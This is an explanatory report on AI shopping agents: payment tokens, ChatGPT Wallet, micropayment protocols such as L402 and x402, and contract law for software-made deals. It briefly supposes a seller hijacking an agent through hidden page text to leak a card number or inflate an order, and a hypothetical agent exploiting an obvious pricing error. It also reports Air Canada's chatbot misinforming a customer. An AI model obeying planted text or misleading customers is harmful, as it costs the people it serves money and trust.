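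Courts and trade customs fill some of the gaps in contracts, and employees use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions. AI models have a good deal of common sense too, and most would guess that toner should fit the printer. AP2's designers deliberately kept language models out of the software that checks mandates, so it can't infer unstated requirements like that one. It reliably checks what the user wrote down, but the user has to rely on the agent for everything else.

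An agent can also ask its principal when it is unsure. It can even ask every time, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet did when it launched in November 2026. Wagman calls such an agent "a faster checkout button, not an agent" and expects the approval step to disappear. Many consumers may want to keep it. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 56% of respondents would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorize payments. People who get too many questions tend to approve without reading, so an agent should save its questions for purchases that are expensive or hard to undo. When the firm buys a $280 box of toner, choosing a seller that takes returns may protect it better than writing a longer mandate.

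## Payment: card purchases and small payments between machines

A mandate records what an agent may buy, but the agent still needs a way to pay. A card works well for a $100 lamp if the agent can use it without learning the card number. But when software buys a single answer from other software for one cent, an ordinary card fee is about thirty times the price.

### Payment tokens

A shopper who gives an agent her card number in a chat enables it to spend up to her credit limit at any shop. A seller who hijacks the agent with hidden text might also get it to reveal the number.

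A payment token is a substitute card number that the card network issues and links to the real card in its own records. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay have used tokens for years. The shop submits the token as it would a card number, and the request goes through the shop's bank to the network. The network looks up the real card and asks the bank that issued it whether to approve the payment. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real number.

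The network can also restrict a token to one agent, one seller or one purchase. A thief who copies a single-purchase token after the sale cannot use it. But a token protects only the card, so an agent that misreads a product page can still use a valid token to buy the wrong item.

### Why fraud filters misread agents

The shop or its payment processor usually gives an order a fraud score before the issuing bank receives the payment request. The score may depend on how old the account is, how quickly the buyer types, whether the buyer's IP address is located near the delivery address, and how many cards have been tried on the same device.

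An agent that runs on its provider's servers does badly on nearly all of these checks. It connects from a data centre that may be a thousand miles from the customer, and it has the same browser settings as thousands of other customers' agents. In the filter's data, these agents look like one machine trying thousands of cards in different names, which is how thieves test stolen numbers.

Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI's tokens work with existing checkouts, but the risk software in front of those checkouts may still refuse an agent's order. OpenAI therefore asks shops to recognise agents' signed requests through Web Bot Auth. It is also working with four fraud-detection companies, including Riskified, and three payment providers, including Stripe.

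If fraud filters start treating purchases by a well-known agent as low-risk, thieves will want to use that agent. A thief could add a stolen card to a genuine account and let the agent shop, and the filter would have fewer clues than before. The most important check would then be the bank's check when the card is added. When Apple Pay was new, thieves loaded stolen cards into it because some banks did this check carelessly.

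### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works first through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both hides the card from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. If a user asks for a desk lamp, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user adds a card, which she has to do only once.
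2. The agent finds a lamp and prepares the order. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. She approves the order with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays the shop with the token, and the charge appears on the real card.
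6. If the lamp is defective, she has the card's usual right to dispute the charge. The shop handles delivery and returns, as it would for any other customer.

Because the token looks like a card, a shop can accept it without a new payment system. But the shop must also let the agent in, and some companies refuse. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines announced two days before the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too.

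So far, OpenAI offers the wallet only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card, a small share of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI takes no cut of the purchases for now.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents buy things without asking. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters report, users would set limits such as a spending cap, a category of goods or a time period. The card system can easily enforce the cap and the period. Categories are harder because a card network normally receives the total and a code for the seller's line of business, but not a list of the items bought. The network could stop an agent with a budget for household goods from paying a casino, but not from buying a television at a shop that also sells lamps. OpenAI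 or the shop would have to check the items to enforce a category limit.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

The wallet is OpenAI's second attempt. In September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT and was meant to extend to Shopify's shops. Fortune (2025) reported that users had to agree to each step and that an encrypted token carried their payment details. Human approval and tokens are also the two main features of the later wallet.

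Few sellers joined Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying inside ChatGPT. In early March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March. OpenAI moved purchases to apps that sellers run inside ChatGPT, and Forrester found that most sellers with such an app send buyers to their own websites to pay.

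Part of the trouble was administrative. The Shopifreaks newsletter *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* reports that systems to collect and pay US state sales taxes were not yet in place. A shop's own checkout already handles these taxes.

Shoppers weren't keen on buying inside AI tools either. Walmart's sales rate was three times lower when customers had to complete the purchase inside ChatGPT than when they clicked through to its website, a Walmart executive said in Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Walmart prefers to have customers on its own site, but a threefold gap is hard to dismiss. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports a survey of adults in the US, the UK and Canada who regularly use AI tools to answer questions. Buying something inside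 the tool was the least common thing they did with it.

The wallet works with existing checkouts, which already charge the right tax, so there is no need to recruit sellers. But it doesn't give shoppers any new reason to buy through an agent. Someone buying a single lamp may save only a minute of typing by approving an agent's order.

### Visa's and Mastercard's programmes

Mastercard announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced Visa Intelligent Commerce the next day. Both programmes issue tokens tied to a particular agent, let the cardholder approve with a fingerprint or face scan, and tell the issuing bank that an agent is involved, but neither gives the agent its own account.

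Visa and Mastercard differ mainly in what they have built around the token. Visa has concentrated on getting agents accepted, through its directory of vetted agents and its deal with OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes the June 2026 plan, which could in principle let ChatGPT's agents pay at any of the more than 175 million places that accept Visa. Mastercard has put more effort into evidence. With Google, it published Verifiable Intent, a format for a signed record that links the cardholder, the instructions and the resulting purchase. That record would be most useful in a dispute. But both networks now supply tokens to ChatGPT Wallet, so a shopper would hardly notice which one her card belongs to.

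American Express has joined too, in what its head of innovation calls an "early phase". It acts as the card network, the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank, so it could compare an approval with the resulting charge without asking another company for data. In China, Alibaba's payment company Alipay has its own protocol and handles purchases in the Qwen app.

Visa is enthusiastic about AI agents making purchases without human approval (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026). Consumers are more hesitant. In a survey that Visa (2026) published in September, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% said they would trust Visa to handle purchases by agents. The second figure serves Visa's interests, but it may also mean that people care more about who will sort out a mistake than about which software made it.

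### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European Union law makes unattended purchases harder. When a customer starts an electronic payment, her bank must normally carry out strong customer authentication, which means checking two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check must also produce a code valid only for a particular amount and payee, so that a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay somebody else.

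A purchase through something like ChatGPT Wallet could meet these rules. The customer would see the shop and the total, then approve with a fingerprint on her own phone, which her bank would accept as the check. She can't give a fingerprint if she is asleep when the agent finds a lamp. She could approve a ceiling of €100 the evening before, and a final price below that would cause little difficulty. The bigger problem is that the agent may still be choosing between shops that evening, so it can't tell the bank whom it will pay in the morning.

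Subscriptions avoid the requirement in a different way. Payments that the seller starts fall outside it, as long as the customer passed a check when she agreed to them. A firm could make such agreements with two toner suppliers and let its agent order from either. But an agent looking for the cheapest lamp may find it at a shop that its user has never heard of and so has no agreement with.

The rules also contain exemptions, which banks may use but don't have to:

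| Exemption | Condition | Use to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | Up to €30 each, until the customer makes five in a row or spends €100 without a check | A few cheap items |
| Trusted payees | The customer has put the seller on a list at her bank | Regular suppliers |
| Low-risk payments | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on how little fraud the payment company has | Many ordinary purchases, if the fraud software trusts the agent |

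The exemption for low-risk payments could cover the lamp, but it depends on the same kind of fraud scoring that agents tend to fail. An open AP2 mandate doesn't solve this either, because the European rules require the customer to approve a payment to a particular payee, and the mandate can only prove that she approved a set of conditions. Legislators could decide that a signed list of sellers and a maximum price are specific enough. Until they do, a European bank that lets an agent shop freely overnight has to fit each purchase into an exemption.

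### What a one-cent payment costs

Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment has long been 2.9% plus $0.30. For a $100 lamp the fee is $3.20. An agent, however, may want a single weather reading, one company's address or one answer from another AI model, any of which might sell for a cent. The fixed $0.30 then matters far more than the percentage. If a seller bills *n* requests of $0.01 together, the fee is

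0.029 × 0.01*n* + 0.30 dollars.

| Requests billed together | Sale | Fee | Fee as a share of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $0.30 | About 3,000% |
| 100 | $1 | $0.33 | 33% |
| 1,000 | $10 | $0.59 | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | $100 | $3.20 | 3.2% |

### Whether prepaid credit is enough

Many software companies already solve the problem shown in the table with prepaid credit. The customer buys $10 of credit with a card, and each request uses up a cent of it. This is enough for an agent that makes thousands of requests to the same few services. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy computing or access to other services within limits set by the user. An agent with that power could top up its own credit by card, which would make prepaying even easier.

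Prepaid credit works badly when an agent buys only once from each of many sellers. Suppose it wants one record from each of 200 small data companies. The data costs $2, but if each company sells credit in $10 blocks, the agent's principal has to pay $2,000 upfront, most of which will never be used. Somebody also has to open 200 accounts, with the same forms and codes that held Sam up.

The principal can keep one balance with a middleman, which adds up what each seller has earned and pays it out once a month. Fewsats and Sapiom have offered agents something close to this. But the middleman has to sign up the sellers, and it holds other people's money, which can bring it under financial regulation. It can also fail or raise its fees.

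People have tried to sell things online for a cent since the 1990s, mostly without success. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that the main obstacle was mental effort, because deciding whether an article is worth a cent takes attention that the reader values at more than a cent. Agents weaken this objection considerably, because they can decide on each purchase within a budget without a person having to think about it.

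So the case for a new way of making small payments is strongest when an agent makes a tiny purchase from a seller it has never used before and may never use again. The lack of an existing relationship matters more to this case than fees do.

### HTTP 402 and L402

When a browser requests a web page, the server's reply includes a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", has existed since the 1990s, but the standard reserved it for future use and never specified how to pay.

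L402, which Lightning Labs introduced in 2020, lets machines make small payments over Bitcoin's Lightning network. Lightning passes payments along chains of prefunded channels without recording each payment on the blockchain, so they are fast and cheap. An agent could use L402, for example, to buy today's kettle prices from a data seller.

The agent requests the prices from the seller's server. The server replies with code 402, a macaroon and a Lightning invoice. The invoice includes the amount and the hash of a secret number, and the macaroon contains the same hash. The agent's wallet pays the invoice. On Lightning, the seller can collect the money only by revealing the secret, so the wallet gets the secret as a receipt. The agent then repeats its request with the macaroon and the secret. The server checks that the secret's hash matches the one in the macaroon and that the macaroon is genuine,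 then sends the prices.

The seller doesn't need to keep an account for the customer or look up the payment. The agent can also reuse the macaroon, so a seller could charge a dollar for a hundred requests, although the seller would then have to count them. As with any macaroon, the agent can add restrictions before passing it to a sub-agent. The drawback is that both sides need Lightning wallets, and most businesses keep their accounts in dollars or euros rather than bitcoin.

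### x402

x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, uses the same status code but mostly stablecoins. Again the agent starts by asking for the kettle prices. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: $0.01 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on a named blockchain, to a particular address, within a set time.
2. The agent's wallet signs a permission to move exactly one cent to that address. The permission has an expiry time and a one-time number.
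3. The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed permission.
4. The server passes the permission to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount and the wallet's balance.
5. The facilitator submits the permission to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The stablecoin's own program moves the cent and refuses any later attempt to use the same one-time number.
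6. The server sends the prices and a receipt.

The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so a dishonest facilitator can't redirect the payment to itself or take two cents instead of one. The payment is vulnerable between the fourth and fifth steps, when the agent could spend the same money elsewhere and make the transfer fail. A seller that sends its data as soon as the check succeeds responds faster but sometimes doesn't get paid, a risk it may well accept for a one-cent answer.

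L402 requires the buyer to pay before repeating its request, while x402 lets the buyer send a signed permission with the request. That makes x402 easier to add to software that already sends web requests. Crypto News Australia's *OpenAI's Next Big Bet* reports that AP2 supports stablecoin payments through x402 and that World uses x402 for small payments by agents. World is backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but is separate from OpenAI.

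x402 isn't free either. Coinbase has charged $0.001 for each payment it handles beyond a monthly free allowance. That is 10% of a one-cent sale, compared with 5.9% for a thousand requests on a card. At these prices, an agent that expects to make more than about 420 one-cent requests to the same seller should cost that seller less if it buys prepaid credit. x402 is cheaper for the 200 strangers.

### Final payments and identity checks

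A stablecoin payment settles within seconds, when the blockchain reduces the buyer's balance and increases the seller's. With a card, the bank approves the purchase at once, but the money moves days later. A seller paid in USDC holds tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for dollars from its reserves. That promise is usually reliable, but in March 2023 USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after a bank that held part of its reserves failed.

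Nobody in this system is responsible for reversing payments. If the kettle prices never arrive, the agent can ask the seller for a refund, but it can't ask a bank for a chargeback. Losing a cent hardly matters, and the agent can avoid that seller in future. For a $200 flight, most people would want to pay by card. Irreversible payments also make a hijacked agent more dangerous, because the money is gone before anyone notices. The simplest defence is to keep very little money in the agent's wallet.

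A wallet can be just a pair of keys, which software can create in a fraction of a second without proof of anyone's identity. This is the feature that appeals most to people who want agents to have their own money. But somebody has to put stablecoins into the wallet, usually by buying them from an exchange, which must by law carry out know-your-customer checks on the buyer. If a firm opens the wallet through a company that holds the keys, that company checks the firm in the same way, so in both cases the checks apply to the principal and not to the agent.

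These checks cover the points where money enters and leaves. In between, an agent could earn stablecoins by selling data to other agents and spend them on computing power, as Xu proposes, without using an exchange. The blockchain would show every payment but not who was behind the addresses. A facilitator can refuse addresses on sanctions lists, though a seller can also run its own facilitator and might skip this check. Regulators may not worry much about one-cent payments, but a million of them come to $10,000, and a launderer might move that sum by spreading the payments across a million wallets.

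Card companies are also adopting stablecoins. PYMNTS reports that Visa has put payouts funded with stablecoins into commercial use. Customers might eventually get a card's protections while banks settle in stablecoins.

### How much agents buy

Visa is best placed to count the card purchases that agents make, but Hobart-Williams reports that it didn't disclose how many of the 281 billion transactions it processed in its latest financial year came from agents. On the company's earnings call on 27 October 2026, its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that agent purchases would remain "very small in the big scheme" of Visa's business over the next four quarters. Even a million agent purchases a day would fit that description, since they would be only about 0.13% of Visa's total. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on.

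On Meta's earnings call of 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse since 8 September, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes were higher than expected.

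Zuckerberg didn't say how many purchases Muse had made. The total would be about $20 million if one user in a hundred had bought one thing at the average price, and $2 billion if every user had. The average is also a poor guide to a typical purchase, because Muse can book travel and a few expensive trips would raise it a lot. Meta has a reason to stress these figures because it plans to charge businesses a fee for sales that Muse helps to complete.

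The $200 average also seems inconsistent with the estimate that Mastercard cites, in which agents' share of online purchases is twice as large by number as by value. That would make their average purchase half the size of the average online purchase. The estimate predates Muse and covers the whole world, so both figures may be right, but neither is strong evidence for or against the other.

Security companies measure agents' activity on retail sites, which includes looking at products as well as buying them. An agent may look at fifty lamps and buy one or none. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security, which sells bot-detection software, attributed roughly 70% of agents' activity on retail sites to Muse during the peak of Cyber Week, the sales period around Black Friday. HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises on the sites it monitors.

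Small payments between machines are easier to count but harder to interpret. Lightning payments are private, so nobody can measure L402 from the outside. x402 payments appear on public blockchains, but the ledger shows only addresses and amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a payment came from an agent buying kettle prices, a programmer testing a wallet, or someone paying himself. Paying oneself costs only the fee, so an owner of two wallets can pass the same dollar back and forth all day to make a service look busy.

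This has already distorted the figures. In October 2025 the number of x402 payments rose to hundreds of thousands a week, largely because people were using the protocol to buy PING, a speculative token. Those payments were real but had little to do with agents that needed data. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk, using data from the analysis firm Artemis, put x402's volume at about $28,000 a day and reported that roughly half of the transactions looked artificial. The $28,000 equals about 140 average purchases through Muse. The figure is months old in a fast-moving market, and one-cent payments would add up to small sums even if they were very common. Still, it suggests that in early 2026 there was little demand for the technology for paying strangers a cent.

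## Contracts made by software

A contract determines what a buyer should get for their money. If an agent orders a lamp while its principal is asleep, she and the shop both need to know whether she has agreed to anything.

In English and American law, a contract usually needs an offer, an acceptance, and an intention on both sides to be bound. Each side must also give something in exchange, as in a sale. Judges infer intention from what people say and do, because they can't observe their thoughts. A shopper who clicks "buy" has therefore agreed to buy, even if she wasn't paying attention.

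Machines have long taken part in making contracts. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment about two trading programs, discusses two older English cases. In the first, from the early 1970s, Lord Denning held that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by keeping it ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting the money in. In the second, from 2007, a court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued for them, even policies they didn't yet know about.

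### Deals that no human reads

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for US states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* uses the same words.

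An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. In an example from the Act's official comments, a carmaker's computer orders parts from a supplier's computer under preset conditions, and the supplier's computer confirms the order. According to the comments, the intention to contract comes from how people programmed and used the machines, even though nobody at either company intends that particular deal.

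Under section 9, an act of someone's electronic agent counts as that person's own act, so a court can't treat the machine as the buyer. If a shopper's AI agent orders a lamp from a shop's checkout software, the contract is between the shopper and the shop.

The commissioners had in mind ordinary programs, which follow preset instructions. But they also foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and noted that courts could interpret the definition to cover it.

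The U.S. *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN Act) has applied nationwide since 2000. Under section 101(h), a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section leaves it to other law to decide whose action it was.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). It takes effect only in countries that enact it. Article 5 resembles the US rules, but the Model Law explicitly covers software that may respond differently to the same input, as AI models do.

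Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, Article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists facts that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a shopping agent, most of these point to the shopper, although the provider controls much of how the agent works. The shopper can't avoid attribution merely because the result surprised her.

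An AI agent can make a contract for its principal, who can't escape it just by showing that she never saw the order. The software can't take on obligations of its own, as the law firm Gamma Law points out in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

These laws prevent a court from rejecting a deal merely because software made it, but older rules still determine whether the agent had authority, whether a mistake undoes the deal, and what the terms are.

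### Undoing an agent's mistake

If a shopper types 10 instead of 1 on a lamp shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to check the order, Section 10 of the Uniform Act lets her cancel it. She has to tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and not have used them. The rule gives shops a reason to add a confirmation screen, because a customer who had a chance to correct her error loses this right.

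Suppose she asks her own agent for one lamp and it orders ten. The right covers only an error that an individual makes in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". Here the software made the error, and the comments exclude that case. The right would not cover a mistyped instruction either, because she would have made that error in dealing with her own agent. She could argue that the agent belongs to its provider, which is another person. But the rule is meant to encourage whoever runs the software to add safeguards, and in this case the shop would bear the consequences of the provider's failure to add them.

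Another part of section 10 might help her more. If a buyer and a seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can undo an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. The comments give the example of a buyer's own computer turning an order for 100 items into one for 1,000. So if a shop had agreed to check orders against signed mandates and skipped the check, a buyer whose mandate allowed one lamp might be able to cancel an order for ten. This wouldn't help the firm whose sub-agent bought toner that didn't fit the printer, because that order would have passed the check.

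Otherwise, section 10 leaves the buyer to the ordinary law of mistake, which makes relief difficult when only one party was mistaken. In most of the US, she would have to show that the error concerned a basic assumption of the deal, that it was significant, and that she hadn't accepted the risk. She would also have to show either that the seller caused the error or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A seller who hid text in a product page to make agents order ten lamps caused the error, but an honest shop that receives an order for ten has no reason to suspect one.

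### Quoine v B2C2

The outcome of the Singapore case depended on what a party knows when its software makes the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. Its program did about 98% of the market-making, which means keeping offers to buy and sell available so that others can trade. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program accordingly. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders.

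The number of existing orders gradually fell. Six days later, so few remained that the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, a director who had designed almost all of its software, had set a fallback price for when the software found too few orders to calculate one. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

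Quoine argued that the traders were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defence. They held that a contract was formed when one program accepted the other's offer. The main rule on one-sided mistakes requires a mistake about a term of the contract, and the majority thought the traders were wrong only about how reliably the exchange would work. Quoine also had to show that B2C2 actually knew of the mistake, or that it should have known and behaved unconscionably.

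Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened. But its program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority could trace the price back to Boonen, who had chosen it. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that buyer. They would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

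The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Boonen had started with a much higher figure, reduced it to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would pay even that. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently saw it, since he emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that the email showed only what he thought after the trades, and that people who let programs trade for them have chosen not to check each deal before it is made.

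The majority's test works only if a person chose the price, or at least the rule that produced it. Suppose an AI agent selling used lamps asks $5,000 for one worth $20, and another AI agent pays. The seller had told her agent to get a good price, and the engineers who trained the model hadn't thought about lamps. A court that asked what each of them knew would find that nobody had planned to exploit a mistaken buyer, so it would uphold the sale even at that price.

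The judgment quotes two academics who had warned that companies could escape the law of mistake by letting software trade unsupervised. The majority responded by looking at what the programmer knew, but limited this test to deterministic programs. That answer is much weaker for AI agents. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly where a computer could be said to "have a mind of its own".

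Many AI agents write notes as they work, so they can also leave evidence that B2C2's program couldn't. A buyer's agent that finds a $100 lamp on sale for $1 might note that the price is probably an error and then order twenty. If an employee did this, a court would normally treat the employer as knowing what the employee knew. It is unclear whether an agent's notes should count as its principal's knowledge if she has never read them. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the state of mind behind automated actions but left the question to judges.

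Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking when the programs traded. But it gives traders less certainty, since a court could undo a deal that both programs completed as designed. Mance accepted, though, that a court could refuse to undo the deal if someone else had since bought the goods in good faith.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Sellers use AI too. Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights at full price,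 and Air Canada later refused him a partial refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website, and said customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares.

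Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort in which a business carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer loses money by relying on it. He did not find that the airline had agreed to a refund, so the case doesn't show that a company must honour every offer its chatbot makes.

A customer may recover more for breach of contract than for misrepresentation. Suppose a shop's AI agent offers a $100 lamp for $40, a shopper accepts, and the shop refuses to deliver. If the two have a contract, she can usually claim the $60 she would have saved. If she can only claim for misrepresentation, damages put her where she would have been without the false information, so she may get nothing if she hasn't paid anything yet.

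Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

### Actual and apparent authority

When a human agent makes a contract for someone else (the principal), courts ask whether the agent had authority. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, in words or by implication. A clerk whose manager tells her to spend up to $300 on toner has actual authority to place a $280 toner order.

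Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. If the clerk has placed $500 orders with the same seller for years and the firm has always paid, another $500 order would probably bind the firm, because the seller doesn't know about the new limit. The firm could then try to recover its loss from the clerk. If she had neither actual nor apparent authority, the firm would owe nothing unless it approved the order afterwards, but the seller could usually sue her.

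Scholars disagree over whether to apply these rules to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools without a will. The appeals judges in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also called a shopping agent a tool, although they were interpreting a hacking law. In law, an agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty, and can be made to pay for exceeding its authority. Software has no legal capacity for any of this, so a seller that dealt with an unauthorized AI agent couldn't sue the agent itself.

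In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for using agency law to give courts a principled way of deciding which of a program's contracts should bind its user. If the law treats the program as only a tool, its user is responsible for the results, however far they depart from her instructions.

The objection that software isn't a legal person is stronger against actual authority, which depends partly on how the agent reasonably understands its instructions. Apparent authority depends on the principal's conduct and the seller's reasonable belief that the agent is authorized, so a court could apply it without deciding whether software understands anything.

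| Order by an AI agent with a $300 limit | If the agent is a tool | If agency law applies |
|---|---|---|
| $280 of toner that doesn't fit the printer | Binds the firm | Probably binds the firm |
| $500 of toner from a seller that doesn't know the limit | Binds the firm | Binds the firm if its conduct led the seller to expect such orders |
| $500 of toner from a seller that has seen the signed limit | Binds the firm unless the law of mistake helps | Doesn't bind the firm |

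A signed mandate makes agency law more useful to the principal. If the mandate sets a $300 limit, a seller that has read it can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $500. But when an agent shops through its user's browser and login, the seller doesn't see any limits.

Authority could have mattered in *Quoine* too. The exchange's software had spent far more bitcoin than the traders owned. Mance thought that Quoine had no actual authority to do this and questioned whether it had apparent authority, but nobody had argued the point.

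### Whether an agent's click accepts the terms

Many online shops ask customers to accept terms of service, which may limit refunds or send disputes to private arbitration. Under the Uniform Act, clicking "I agree" can both form a contract and sign it, but the signer must be a person who intends to sign. An AI agent isn't a person, but section 9 attributes its act to its principal, and section 14 allows a contract to form even if nobody knows its terms. An agent's click therefore probably binds a principal who told it to buy something and let it decide the details. If she had told it never to accept arbitration, the dispute would again be about the agent's authority.

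The shop also has to prove whose click it was. The comments suggest showing that nobody could have obtained the goods or information without clicking the button. That proves somebody clicked, but the shop still needs a login, signature or payment record to link the click to a particular customer.

US courts also generally ask whether a website showed its terms clearly enough for a reasonable user to notice them. They consider factors such as the size and colour of the text and how close the link is to the button. An agent that reads the code behind the page can find a pale grey link as easily as a bold one, and it can read forty pages of terms in seconds. Shops may therefore argue that an agent always has notice. If courts accepted this, a shop could put harsh terms where only software would find them, and customers who used agents would lose this protection.

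Some terms, including Amazon's, prohibit automated tools, so an agent that accepts them may put its principal in breach with the same click.

A shop may also send notice of new terms to an inbox that only an agent reads. Under section 15, the notice counts as received when it reaches the inbox that the recipient uses for such messages, even if no person knows about it. But receiving a notice doesn't by itself mean agreeing to it. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", and its contract allowed it to change the terms without notice. The Singapore judges still held that nothing in the contract entitled it to cancel the trades.

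### A proposed rule for unexpected orders

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law is an optional rule that countries can adopt for unexpected actions by software. Under this rule, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

If a shopper's agent orders ten lamps instead of one, the rule probably won't help her, because people do sometimes buy ten lamps. If it orders ten thousand for delivery to a small flat, the shop should realise something is wrong. The rule can't help if the agent buys toner that doesn't fit her printer, because the seller has never seen the printer.

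Article 8 might have changed the result in *Quoine*. The traders couldn't reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, but Boonen recognised a breakdown as soon as he looked into them. The article doesn't specify when the other party must have had this knowledge, so a court would have to choose between the time of the trades and the time Boonen looked into them.

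The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all countries in December 2024. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a new Commonwealth model law is meant to help member countries adopt the Model Law and other recent UNCITRAL texts. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, but adoption took decades.

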